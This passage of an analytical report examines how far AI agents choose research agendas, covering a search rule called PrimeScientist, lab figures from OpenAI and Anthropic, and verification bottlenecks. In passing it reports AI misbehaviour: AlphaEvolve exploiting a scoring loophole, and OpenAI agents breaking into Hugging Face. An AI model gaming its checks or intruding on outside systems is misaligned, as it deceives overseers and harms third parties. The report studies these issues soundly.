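An untested child has no results, so its weight combines its parent's value with the reflector's estimate *P*(*v*):

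*w*(*v*) = (*Q*(parent) × √*P*(*v*))^α

If the parent's value is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.64, the untested plan is ranked as if its value were 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Since the estimate is never above 1, even a very high estimate from the reflector cannot give an untested plan a higher value than its parent.

After each test, the system updates *Q* for the plan and everything above it in the tree. *Q* is the average score of the tested plans in a branch, including the one at the top. If a plan that scored 0.6 has a child that scores 0.7, the branch's value rises to 0.65. But if a child scores more than 0.05 below its parent's current value, the system drops it and leaves its score out of the average, which keeps one bad experiment from lowering a good branch's value. A branch can therefore keep a value of 0.6 even if many of its new ideas fail badly, so *Q* may overstate how well the next idea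 from that branch will score.

In one test task, PrimeScientist had to explain why separately trained neural networks learn to recognise the same images early in training. Its first plan compared normal training with training on scrambled images and random labels, and scored 0.689. The reflector then proposed two other directions, incorrect labels and network design. PrimeScientist tested and extended both, but dropped a low-scoring extension of the incorrect-label experiments. The work on network design led to experiments that shuffled parts of the images, which scored 0.857. A plan to compare training settings was still untested when the search ended. AutoResearch needed 30 attempts to reach the same score, compared with PrimeScientist's 12.

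### How much the rule helps

That task was one of 12 from FIRE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents try to rediscover published findings about AI. An agent's score measures how closely its conclusions match the published ones. Yu and colleagues ran PrimeScientist and AutoResearch on GPT-5, giving each 1.5 million tokens per task. PrimeScientist's average score was 0.774, 10.3% higher than AutoResearch's 0.702. It also made 50.6% fewer attempts, averaging 13.3 per task against 27.

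PrimeScientist's higher average score is limited evidence that it is the better system. Each system ran just one search per task, and PrimeScientist did better on six tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. Two-thirds of its advantage came from a single task, about whether language models favour certain positions in multiple-choice questions. Without that task, PrimeScientist averaged 0.753 and AutoResearch 0.727. AutoResearch also reached the limit of 30 attempts on four tasks, and might have improved with more.

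PrimeScientist reduces the number of attempts more consistently than it improves scores. On eight tasks that involved making programs faster or smaller, PrimeScientist averaged 10 attempts and AutoResearch averaged 17.5. PrimeScientist's average score was higher, but only because AutoResearch scored zero on a task with a strict accuracy threshold. Yu and colleagues then ran three searches per system on six of the tasks with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. Both systems had an average score of 0.436, and PrimeScientist made 24% fewer attempts.

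Both systems had the same token budget, so halving the number of attempts didn't halve the tokens used. In one set of tests, planning took 38% of PrimeScientist's tokens. That is a good use of tokens if each attempt trains a large model for hours, but a poor one if attempts need little compute. Planning can also be a poor use of a small budget. On a database task, PrimeScientist trailed AutoResearch by 0.42 to 0.52 with 250,000 tokens, but led by 0.57 to 0.54 with a million.

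To test whether the selection rule itself helped, Yu and colleagues replaced it and left the rest of PrimeScientist unchanged. One alternative was UCT, a standard rule that gives a bonus to branches the system has seldom tried.

| Selection rule | Average score with GPT-5, eight tasks | Average score with GPT-5-mini, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeScientist's rule | 0.598 | 0.537 |
| Always the best branch | 0.563 | Not tested |
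| α fixed at 10 | Not tested | 0.507 |
| α fixed at 3 | Not tested | 0.452 |
| UCT | 0.551 | Not tested |
| Random choice | 0.546 | 0.502 |

PrimeScientist's rule came first both times, but random choice was not far behind. Oddly, fixing α at 3 did worse than both random choice (equivalent to an α of 0) and an α of 10. Each fixed rule had only two searches per task, so some of these differences are probably luck.

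Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* that luck matters a great deal in this kind of research. They tested 30 search methods on 12 combinations of a language model and a mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. To measure how much results vary by chance, they ran the simplest method, which always alters the best program so far, 30 or 100 times on each combination. None of the other methods reliably beat it. The most promising one picked an earlier program at random 20% of the time, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for the number of methods tested. OpenEvolve's full method did worst. The models were fairly small, so the results might not hold for the strongest ones.

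Gupta and colleagues did get better results by moving effort between searches. They started 12 searches with various rules and stopped the weakest after a quarter, a half and three-quarters of a full run, leaving five, then two, then one. This costs as much as five full searches:

12 × ¼ + 5 × ¼ + 2 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 5

The best result averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five full runs of the simplest method and 82.49% for five runs of a method picked at random. Early scores made this possible because the ranking of the searches halfway through correlated with the final ranking at above 0.70 for 11 of the 12 combinations. After a tenth of the run, the correlations were between 0 and 0.47, so stopping searches that early would sometimes be no better than guessing. These results support PrimeScientist's approach of spreading effort widely at first and narrowing it later, though the gain over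 the simplest method was small.

### From computers to laboratories

All of PrimeScientist's tests ran on computers. The task closest to laboratory science was predicting the energies of transparent conducting materials from existing data, and AutoResearch did very slightly better on it than PrimeScientist.

In principle, laboratories have more to gain from making fewer attempts, because a few extra hours of planning by an agent is little time compared with weeks of synthesis. But the rule would need changes before it could be used for something like the spinel campaign, in which agents chose battery materials for a robotic laboratory to make. PrimeScientist normally uses the result of each attempt to choose the next, whereas the agents in that campaign had to choose a whole furnace batch before seeing any of its results.

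PrimeScientist's budget also counts only tokens. Yu and colleagues say the same formula would work for any resources that can be converted to a common unit such as dollars, but they leave separate limits on different resources to future work. A laboratory may need separate limits because it can run out of furnace time while it still has plenty of money. Failed experiments are also harder to interpret in a laboratory. PrimeScientist may drop a plan after one low score, which could come from a contaminated sample. The FIRE-Bench tests reduced this risk by running every plan twice and keeping the higher score, but doing so in a laboratory would double the demand for furnaces.

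### When the score is misleading

All of these systems need a way to judge each attempt, and most need a numerical score. People choose the task, the budget and usually the scoring method. For example, AlphaEvolve's users write the program that scores its results. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) finds that agents can take over designing and evaluating solutions in computer systems research, which covers areas such as networks and databases. In a survey of 31 doctoral students, these two tasks took up about 40% of researchers' time. People still have to choose the problem and build the test.

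Some goals are hard to turn into a useful score. If every failed attempt gets zero, the scores don't show which one came closest. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, one of which was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, they explain that AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which rewards getting closer, than with the more obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch.

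A score can also be wrong. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes, such as a scoring program that was supposed to check a condition everywhere but checked it only at certain points. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes one remedy, a second agent that looks for such tricks and rejects the programs that use them.

Scoring errors do more damage when the scores determine where the remaining effort goes. Suppose a bug gives a worthless branch a perfect score of 1, and a correctly scored branch has a value of 0.6. PrimeScientist's rule would choose the worthless branch 63% of the time with a full budget and 99% of the time with a tenth of it left. Other search methods have the same weakness. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that gave perfect scores whatever the data and ruined the rest of the search.

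Hambardzumyan and colleagues also measured the harm from less dramatic errors by comparing their agent's results in 30 past data-science contests with those of the human entrants. When the agent graded its own work, it beat about 57% of entrants after 24 hours and 56% after 72. When the grading was fixed and hidden from the agent, it beat 72% after 24 hours and 76% after 72, so extra time helped only when the score was trustworthy. They found that inconsistent grading was a better explanation for the lack of progress than the one earlier researchers had given, because the problem disappeared when the grading was consistent. Those researchers had thought that agents fit their solutions too closely to the validation data, the examples that guide the search, and so did worse on the final test.

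Even an error-free score can be a poor measure of value. FIRE-Bench scores agreement with published findings, so a true discovery that isn't among them gets no credit. This is fine for a test, but real research has no answer key. In the spinel campaign, the most interesting result may have been an impurity that seemed to make one mixture conduct better. A score based on spinel purity would rank that mixture lower, and PrimeScientist might drop it.

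People also influence the search through what they tell the AI. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a certain kind of geometric set and got mediocre results. They then told it how small such a set could be, without explaining how to build one, and it eventually found sets of about that size. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem.

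### Comparing unlike fields

A foundation might want to use a rule like PrimeScientist's to divide money among battery chemistry, cancer biology and pure mathematics. It would need a value for each on a common scale, and the scale matters even within one field. Suppose two image classifiers make errors on 4% and 5% of images, and an older one made errors on 6%. Here is how often PrimeScientist's rule would choose the better classifier with a tenth of the budget left:

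| Score | Better classifier | Worse classifier | Chance of choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images correct | 0.96 | 0.95 | 53% |
| Share of the old errors removed | 0.33 | 0.17 | 99.9% |

Both scores are reasonable and rank the classifiers in the same order, but one splits the remaining effort almost evenly and the other gives nearly all of it to a single classifier.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues have their system choose solutions by rank because the size of scores varies so much between tasks. To average AIDE's results across contests, Jiang and colleagues used the share of human entrants it beat. But ranks don't measure how much a result matters. For example, beating 90% of entrants at predicting taxi fares is not obviously more important than beating 60% at detecting eye disease.

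Fujimura's agent compared questions about bird calls and wetlands by adding up scores for qualities such as impact and novelty. Somebody has to decide which qualities to include and how much each one counts. A foundation could likewise assign a value to each kind of result and leave the remaining decisions to the rule. Those values would then determine most of the agenda. If two fields were otherwise equal, raising one field's value by a fifth would increase its share of the choices from 50% to 86% by the time a tenth of the budget was left.

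## How much of the choosing has been handed over so far

The fullest evidence on how much choice people have given to AI comes from companies that use agents to build new AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on this work, but most of the figures measure how much the agents do, and only a few help show who decides what the agents work on.

### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

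eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure adds up the time of all the agents running at once, including those that other agents launched. If ten agents spend eight hours on the same bug, that counts as ten workdays, even if one agent would have been enough.

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish a task without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied a lot by type of task. Two of the figures below come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

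| Task | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run trained models | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. As people learn what agents are good at, they will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same.

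These success rates are for work that somebody had already chosen. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' remaining weaknesses. OpenAI said in September that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

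### Planning as a share of agents' output

OpenAI sorted the agents' work by type, using a classification from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho introduced the classification in June 2026, according to Envisioning. They modelled it on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, whose entries for computer scientists are too vague to track automation. The classification divides AI research into six phases.

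| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and testing models, and operating the hardware |
| Analyze | Experiments, models and other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions |

The "Decide" phase is close to what this report calls agenda-setting, though research ideas come under "Design". OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens from January to August 2026 into these phases. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and monitoring training runs also grew noticeably, while high-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens.

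This finding fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities but only weakly supports it, because making a decision takes far fewer words than carrying it out. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 described forming hypotheses as quick and implementing them as slow, and considered both crucial. Suppose an agent suggests in 300 tokens that a team test a new way of ordering its training data. The team agrees, and agents produce 3 million tokens of code and analysis to run the test. Planning then makes up only 0.01% of the output, even though it determined the purpose of the rest. Counting words can also overstate an agent's role in choosing, since an agent can write fifty pages of plans that nobody follows.

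The amount of planning done by agents can also grow quickly while its share stays small. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers* reports that agent output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. If planning had stayed at 1% of the total throughout, the amount of planning would also have risen 124-fold.

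The most serious problem is that the calculation leaves out people. It compares the agents' planning only with their other work, so the result would be the same whether agents made 1% or 50% of the laboratory's decisions. A better measure would record who proposed each experiment, as was done for the 352 samples in the spinel campaign, and how often a person rejected or changed the proposal.

Agents can also affect an agenda without planning anything. In an Anthropic staff survey, employees said that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done. People presumably chose most of those tasks themselves, but did so because agents had reduced the time and effort involved. An agent that summarises results also affects which experiments seem worth repeating.

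### Credit for ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from, which is closer to asking who sets the agenda. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports their answers by team. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea. (Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

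Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. So the change is real but limited to one area, and the evidence for it is a few people's recollections. Credit is also hard to divide when an idea works only after somebody modifies it.

What staff report may be unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to assess the risks of its models' contribution to AI research. METR concluded that the results were of little use as evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Its earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. OpenAI's researchers might give a tool too little credit for their best ideas, or too much if they enjoy using it.

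Researchers at OpenAI believe they are still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses more compute on it. One pretraining researcher agreed that people were better at picking ideas, but had no confidence that this would last.

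The same researchers value agents highly as labour. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team or, in a separate question, 30% of the team's compute. These trades were hypothetical, but researchers can still depend heavily on agents to carry out their ideas while trusting themselves to choose which ideas to pursue.

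### Who allocates compute and staff

Researchers need compute to test ideas for new models. At OpenAI, they have to apply to senior executives for it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Several people close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often had requests refused or received too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed that the company was retreating from long-term research, saying that such research still received most of its compute and that researchers had started hundreds of bottom-up projects. In both accounts, people rather than AI decide how to divide the compute.

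A safety restriction has also changed what OpenAI studies, without much reducing the total amount of research. On August 7, after early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, the company restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in one set of training workloads fell by 59%. Compute for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of that drop. OpenAI also had anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the compute they could no longer use on Astra.

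The allocation of staff also changed. Between January and September, the documented workweeks that staff spent on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) rose by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI attributes this to new hires and to researchers who moved from other work. The increase sped up after OpenAI responded to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' behaviour helped change the research agenda, but only because people treated it as a reason to study something different.

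The 77% figure counts human effort, so it does not show how much agent time or compute went to safety. In one week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% for the part of that research driven by AI. Anthropic considers these figures conservative and points out that some safety research needs more human expertise than compute.

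### What Anthropic and METR have measured

Anthropic has also tried to measure who leads its research, through an R&D Automation Index that uses another scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

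Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work, but "leads" is misleading about who sets the agenda. Someone still has to write the high-level prompt, which usually means choosing the problem. Only at AL5 would an AI system identify the problem itself, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy the solution. Claude did not reach that level in any area Anthropic measured. The estimates come from internal records such as chat messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

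Anthropic has tested one kind of choice more directly by comparing models' suggestions for the next step in a research session with what the human researcher chose. According to gentic.news, the best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and a newer model, Mythos Preview, reached 64% by April 2026. This is some of the strongest evidence that models are acquiring research taste, but it only covers choices within a project that already has a goal. Anthropic still considers people better at choosing which problems matter and recognising a dead end.

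METR investigated Anthropic's research using about 15 interviews with key staff and a large amount of internal data, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders can't check how far this division of work extends to choosing projects.

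### Open problems in mathematics

Choosing a question and answering it are easier to separate in mathematics, where people often state a problem precisely decades before anyone solves it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the model solved or made some progress on 372 problems. That is about 9% of the total.

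The model did not choose the 4,000 problems, and using one prompt for each meant that OpenAI hardly had to choose among them either. Suppose the same 9% were within reach of a mathematician who had time for only ten. Picking at random would give about one success, while perfect taste would give ten. A model that can attempt all 4,000 finds the same 372 in any order. (A single prompt does not mean equal effort, since a model may give up quickly on one problem and work for hours on another.)

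When attempts take so few resources, the important choice is which problems to list. A list of open problems can include only questions already stated, so it leaves out any that would need a new concept. The 9% also depends on how hard the listed problems were and is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do on another list.

People played a larger part in a result that Google DeepMind announced in December 2026. A team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*. The conjecture is a set of predictions about class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation into primes. It dates from the 1980s, so the agents did not pose the question. Pagano may have picked the case to work on, or he may only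 have advised the agents on how to prove it.

Anthropic's result on 3-SAT involved less guidance. The problem is to decide whether yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a faster method. A Claude model found the core of this method without human input.

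A model can find an algorithm with no human input even when a person gave it the problem. In this case the problem was famous, and OpenAI refuted the same assumption in the same month, which suggests that both companies were aiming their models at well-known targets. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is even better known. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved it in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

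Models do make many smaller choices while solving such problems. A long proof depends on intermediate statements, and a model has to decide which ones to try to prove and when to abandon an approach. The goal stays fixed, but the model decides how much effort to spend on each approach. The agents in the spinel campaign had similar authority over their samples.

### Whether people will keep choosing the problems

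When Battleday and Gershman called finding a problem the "hard problem" of science in 2024, they did not mean only revolutions like relativity. Every new graduate student has to work out what to study, and ordinary science is not a catalogue of problems waiting for students to solve them. (Parts of mathematics do have such catalogues, which is one reason to be careful about applying OpenAI's results to other fields.)

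Battleday and Gershman divide the hard problem into deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and deciding what constraints it should satisfy. Once scientists have done both, searching for the theory is an easy problem in this sense, however much work it takes. In practice, scientists go back and forth between defining a problem and trying to solve it, because the attempt often shows them that they chose the wrong problem.

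In the 1980s, a program called STAHLp "discovered" oxygen by resolving a contradiction between two statements about mercury. But its designers had selected those statements from a mass of conflicting observations and put them in a form the program could use. Antoine Lavoisier, unlike the program, first had to decide that air belonged in chemistry at all. Most chemists on the European continent did not then think air could combine with other substances, and until he rejected that view, it made no sense to weigh the gases in a reaction and expect the totals to balance.

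AlphaFold's designers also changed the question. Biologists had wanted to explain the steps by which a chain of amino acids folds. The designers tried to predict only the final shape, which let them use a huge amount of data on related proteins that is of little help in explaining the folding process. Choosing a question that suited the available data and methods was an important part of their success.

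Battleday and Gershman's claim that existing AI could not do even the modest problem-finding of graduate students now looks dated. Since then, Fujimura's agents have chosen questions and completed studies on them, though rather dull ones, and Codex has contributed ideas to the training of a leading model. Nothing in the OpenAI or Anthropic figures resembles Lavoisier's change to what counted as chemistry. The spinel campaign could not test for such a change either, because people had fixed its goal.

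People who expect humans to keep choosing the problems can point to the lack of a good verifier. A model can use a proof checker to find out at once whether a proof is correct, but it has no equally fast way to find out whether a question was worth asking. AI judges overrate the novelty of questions written by AI, and the AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested lost their advantage once researchers had carried them out. Training on such judgements could make proposals more impressive without improving the questions. Bisht and colleagues also argue that today's AI scientists are not built for autonomous discovery.

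Khosrowi describes another argument for leaving the choice to people, which is that setting priorities is their job whatever AI can do. Battleday and Gershman say that social, aesthetic and practical considerations help define a scientific problem. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the main challenge in automating AI research is keeping people involved.

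The human advantage in choosing questions, however, may be small to begin with. Expert reviewers are poor at predicting which projects will succeed, and in five months Anthropic's models went from proposing next steps as good as researchers' to usually proposing better ones. Taste in questions can also be taught. Battleday and Gershman themselves compare building an AI scientist to training a student, whose adviser explains which problems matter and which explanations count. Where experiments are cheap, an agent might even need little taste, because it could try many questions and continue with those that give promising results.

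People may also keep final approval but lose much of the choice. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. Someone supervising 16 agents can't examine every alternative the agents rejected. If the agents suggest and rank the options, a researcher who approves the top one has made the decision only in a limited sense.

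The argument about ability seems likely to weaken first in AI research, where many experiments show within hours or days whether an idea helped. A model can learn from thousands of such choices there, but from far fewer in fields where the value of a question takes ten years to become clear. The argument about priorities could hold however much models improve, but only if people have enough time and information to set those priorities themselves. OpenAI, at least, does not assume that people will always be the ones to find the questions. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

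## When results outrun the people who check and read them

As AI makes ideas and results easier to produce, research becomes limited by how much people can check and read. Suppose the researchers in a field can properly read 110 papers a month between them. If the field produces 100, they can read everything, and the order hardly matters. Now suppose AI doubles the output to 200, of which 150 are about familiar topics and 50 about unfamiliar ones. Then 90 papers a month go unread, and the readers need a rule for choosing.

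| How readers choose | Familiar papers read | Unfamiliar papers read |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 82 | About 28 |
| Familiar topics first | 110 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar topics first | 60 | 50 |

Reading the oldest papers first would keep the mix fair, but after a year 1,080 papers would be waiting, and a new one would wait almost ten months to be read. Researchers build on what they have read, so the rule for choosing what to read also affects which questions they ask next. Real fields have many readers with different interests who don't all follow one rule, but habits that most of them share, such as starting with well-known authors, have much the same effect.

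The number of papers could double even if AI wrote none of them. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, imagines a mathematician who devises a whole proof herself. A language model finds a 1990s paper that contains most of one step, finds a counterexample to a false step that would have taken her weeks, and speeds up her program. She finishes in half the time, and if she spends the time she saved on more papers, other people have more to read.

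### What scientists report

The broadest data on this shift come from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, started with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models. They used classifiers to remove personal and educational use, kept the occupations that do most research, and picked out the scientific work within them. About 360,000 conversations remained, 42% of which involved quantitative analysis and modelling, according to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). The team also listed 2,690 specialised scientific models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

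| Survey answer | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| AI saves me time (on average, about 7 hours a week) | About 75% |
| My main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 44% |
| My backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| Physical experiments and data collection now hold me back most | 24% |
| I spend over a tenth of the time saved on checking AI output | 89% of those who save time |
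| I spend over a quarter of it on checking | 46% of those who save time |

For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter of that time is an hour and three-quarters of checking. According to Sina, scientists put nearly 30% of the saved time into producing more research and only about 20% into experiments and data collection. Much of the saved time therefore probably adds to the research waiting to be checked and read.

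The survey is good evidence that many scientists feel this pressure, but weaker evidence of its size. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the team recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users. The scientists also answered from memory, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in laboratory funding. The Gemini records can't establish the size of the pressure either, because they show what scientists asked an AI system, not what they failed to test.

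A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a laboratory used to have 10 ideas a month and could test 8, and now has 100 and can test 10, with the quality of the ideas spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the laboratory can rank ideas perfectly, the average quality of those it tests rises from 59 to 95. If it can only pick at random, the average stays at 50, and the extra ideas don't help. This assumes that the new ideas are as good as the old ones, which nobody has measured. Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the team did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

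The benefit therefore depends on choosing well. Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on Google's Co-Scientist team, told R&D World that the constraint is moving from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. Codreanu expects AI to help with that choice by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, much as Fujimura's agent scored its questions.

### Cheap conjectures and expensive tests

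Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* uses the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers propose bold conjectures and then try to refute them. AI agents have made conjectures easy to produce, but trying to refute them mostly still requires equipment, materials and institutions. In most fields, the gap between the number of conjectures proposed and the number tested is therefore widening.

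The limit on the resulting speed-up is simple arithmetic, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of a project *s* times faster, the project takes

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

of its former time. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, takes the case where reading the literature and forming hypotheses account for 5% of a project. Making them 100 times faster leaves 95.05% of the original time. If experiments take 60% of the project, merely doubling their speed would save 30%.

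The formula assumes that the project needs the same experiments as before. Better conjectures could reduce the number needed, as one of Google DeepMind's examples suggests. In the liver fibrosis study, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs to test and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and promoted regrowth, and neither of Peltz's helped. If results like this were typical, each experiment would be more useful and the queue would matter less. But this is one comparison of five drugs, and it comes from the company that makes the system.

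Researchers who can't wait for a result to be checked may use it anyway. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses "verification debt" to mean that the grounds for relying on a result are incomplete, whether or not the result is true. These debts add up when a conclusion depends on several results. If five results each have an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%.

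Science had a backlog of unchecked results before AI. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) notes that only 36% of the psychology studies in a large 2015 replication project gave a statistically significant result when repeated. The paper also warns that the gap between output and checking could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. That range is not a serious forecast, because it is extrapolated from the length of tasks that agents can complete rather than the number of results they publish, and it assumes that people's capacity to check stays constant.

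### Correctness, truth and importance

Checking can mean confirming that an argument is correct, that a claim is true of the world, or that a result is important. A report of a promising solid electrolyte would have to pass all three checks.

| What to check | For a solid electrolyte | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the predicted conductivity follow from the assumptions? | A proof checker or a recalculation |
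| Truth about the world | Does a real sample conduct that well? | Making the material and measuring it |
| Importance | Does anyone need such a material, or learn anything from it? | Human judgement, sometimes years later |

Proof checkers such as Lean have made it much easier to establish that a claim is correct, at least when somebody can state it formally. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes extending this to other sciences. An AI system lists every assumption the researcher has left unstated, and the researcher approves or rejects each one. The system then derives the result in Lean, which checks the reasoning. The researcher has to read a list of assumptions instead of the whole derivation, which could require much less attention.

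Everything then depends on the list. Suppose a researcher approves the assumption that ions in a crystal face an energy barrier of 0.25 electronvolts, when the true barrier is 0.31. Conductivity depends exponentially on the barrier, so at room temperature the prediction is too high by a factor of about

e^(0.06/0.0257) ≈ 10

Lean would accept every step, because the arithmetic is right. The fast simulations that screen electrolytes make this kind of mistake, and only a measurement would reveal it.

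The difference between correctness and truth helps explain why AI has sped up some fields more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that the fields best able to remove bottlenecks in validation will speed up the most. Mathematicians can check a formal proof on a computer. In medicine, AI can search health records for patients eligible for a clinical trial, which may shorten recruitment, but the patients still have to take the drug for the full length of the trial.

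Proof checkers and experiments can't establish whether a result is important. When OpenAI released its 722 mathematics manuscripts, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians give each other credit for solving open problems because solutions usually bring new understanding. A company that solves hundreds of problems with simple prompts and posts the answers in a form few people can use gets the credit without providing much of the understanding.

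Producing proofs faster than people can read them could distort the research agenda even if every proof is correct. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never writing out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's reason to do so. An AI proof that nobody can follow might likewise remove the credit for working on a famous problem before people understand the answer. Mathematicians could counter this by giving more credit for clear explanations of known results.

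### More papers and a weaker signal of quality

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues measured how scientists' output changes when they start to write with AI. They used 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review), 28,000 peer review reports and 246 million records of people opening scientific documents online.

Researchers writing in *Science* dated each author's adoption of language models from the first manuscript whose text showed statistical signs of one. They then compared adopters' monthly submissions before and after that date with those of similar authors who had not adopted. Adopters' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background.

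The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused all of this increase. Scientists may start using a writing tool when they already have several projects ready to write up. The method also misses authors who edit out the signs of AI use, and some of them may be in the comparison group.

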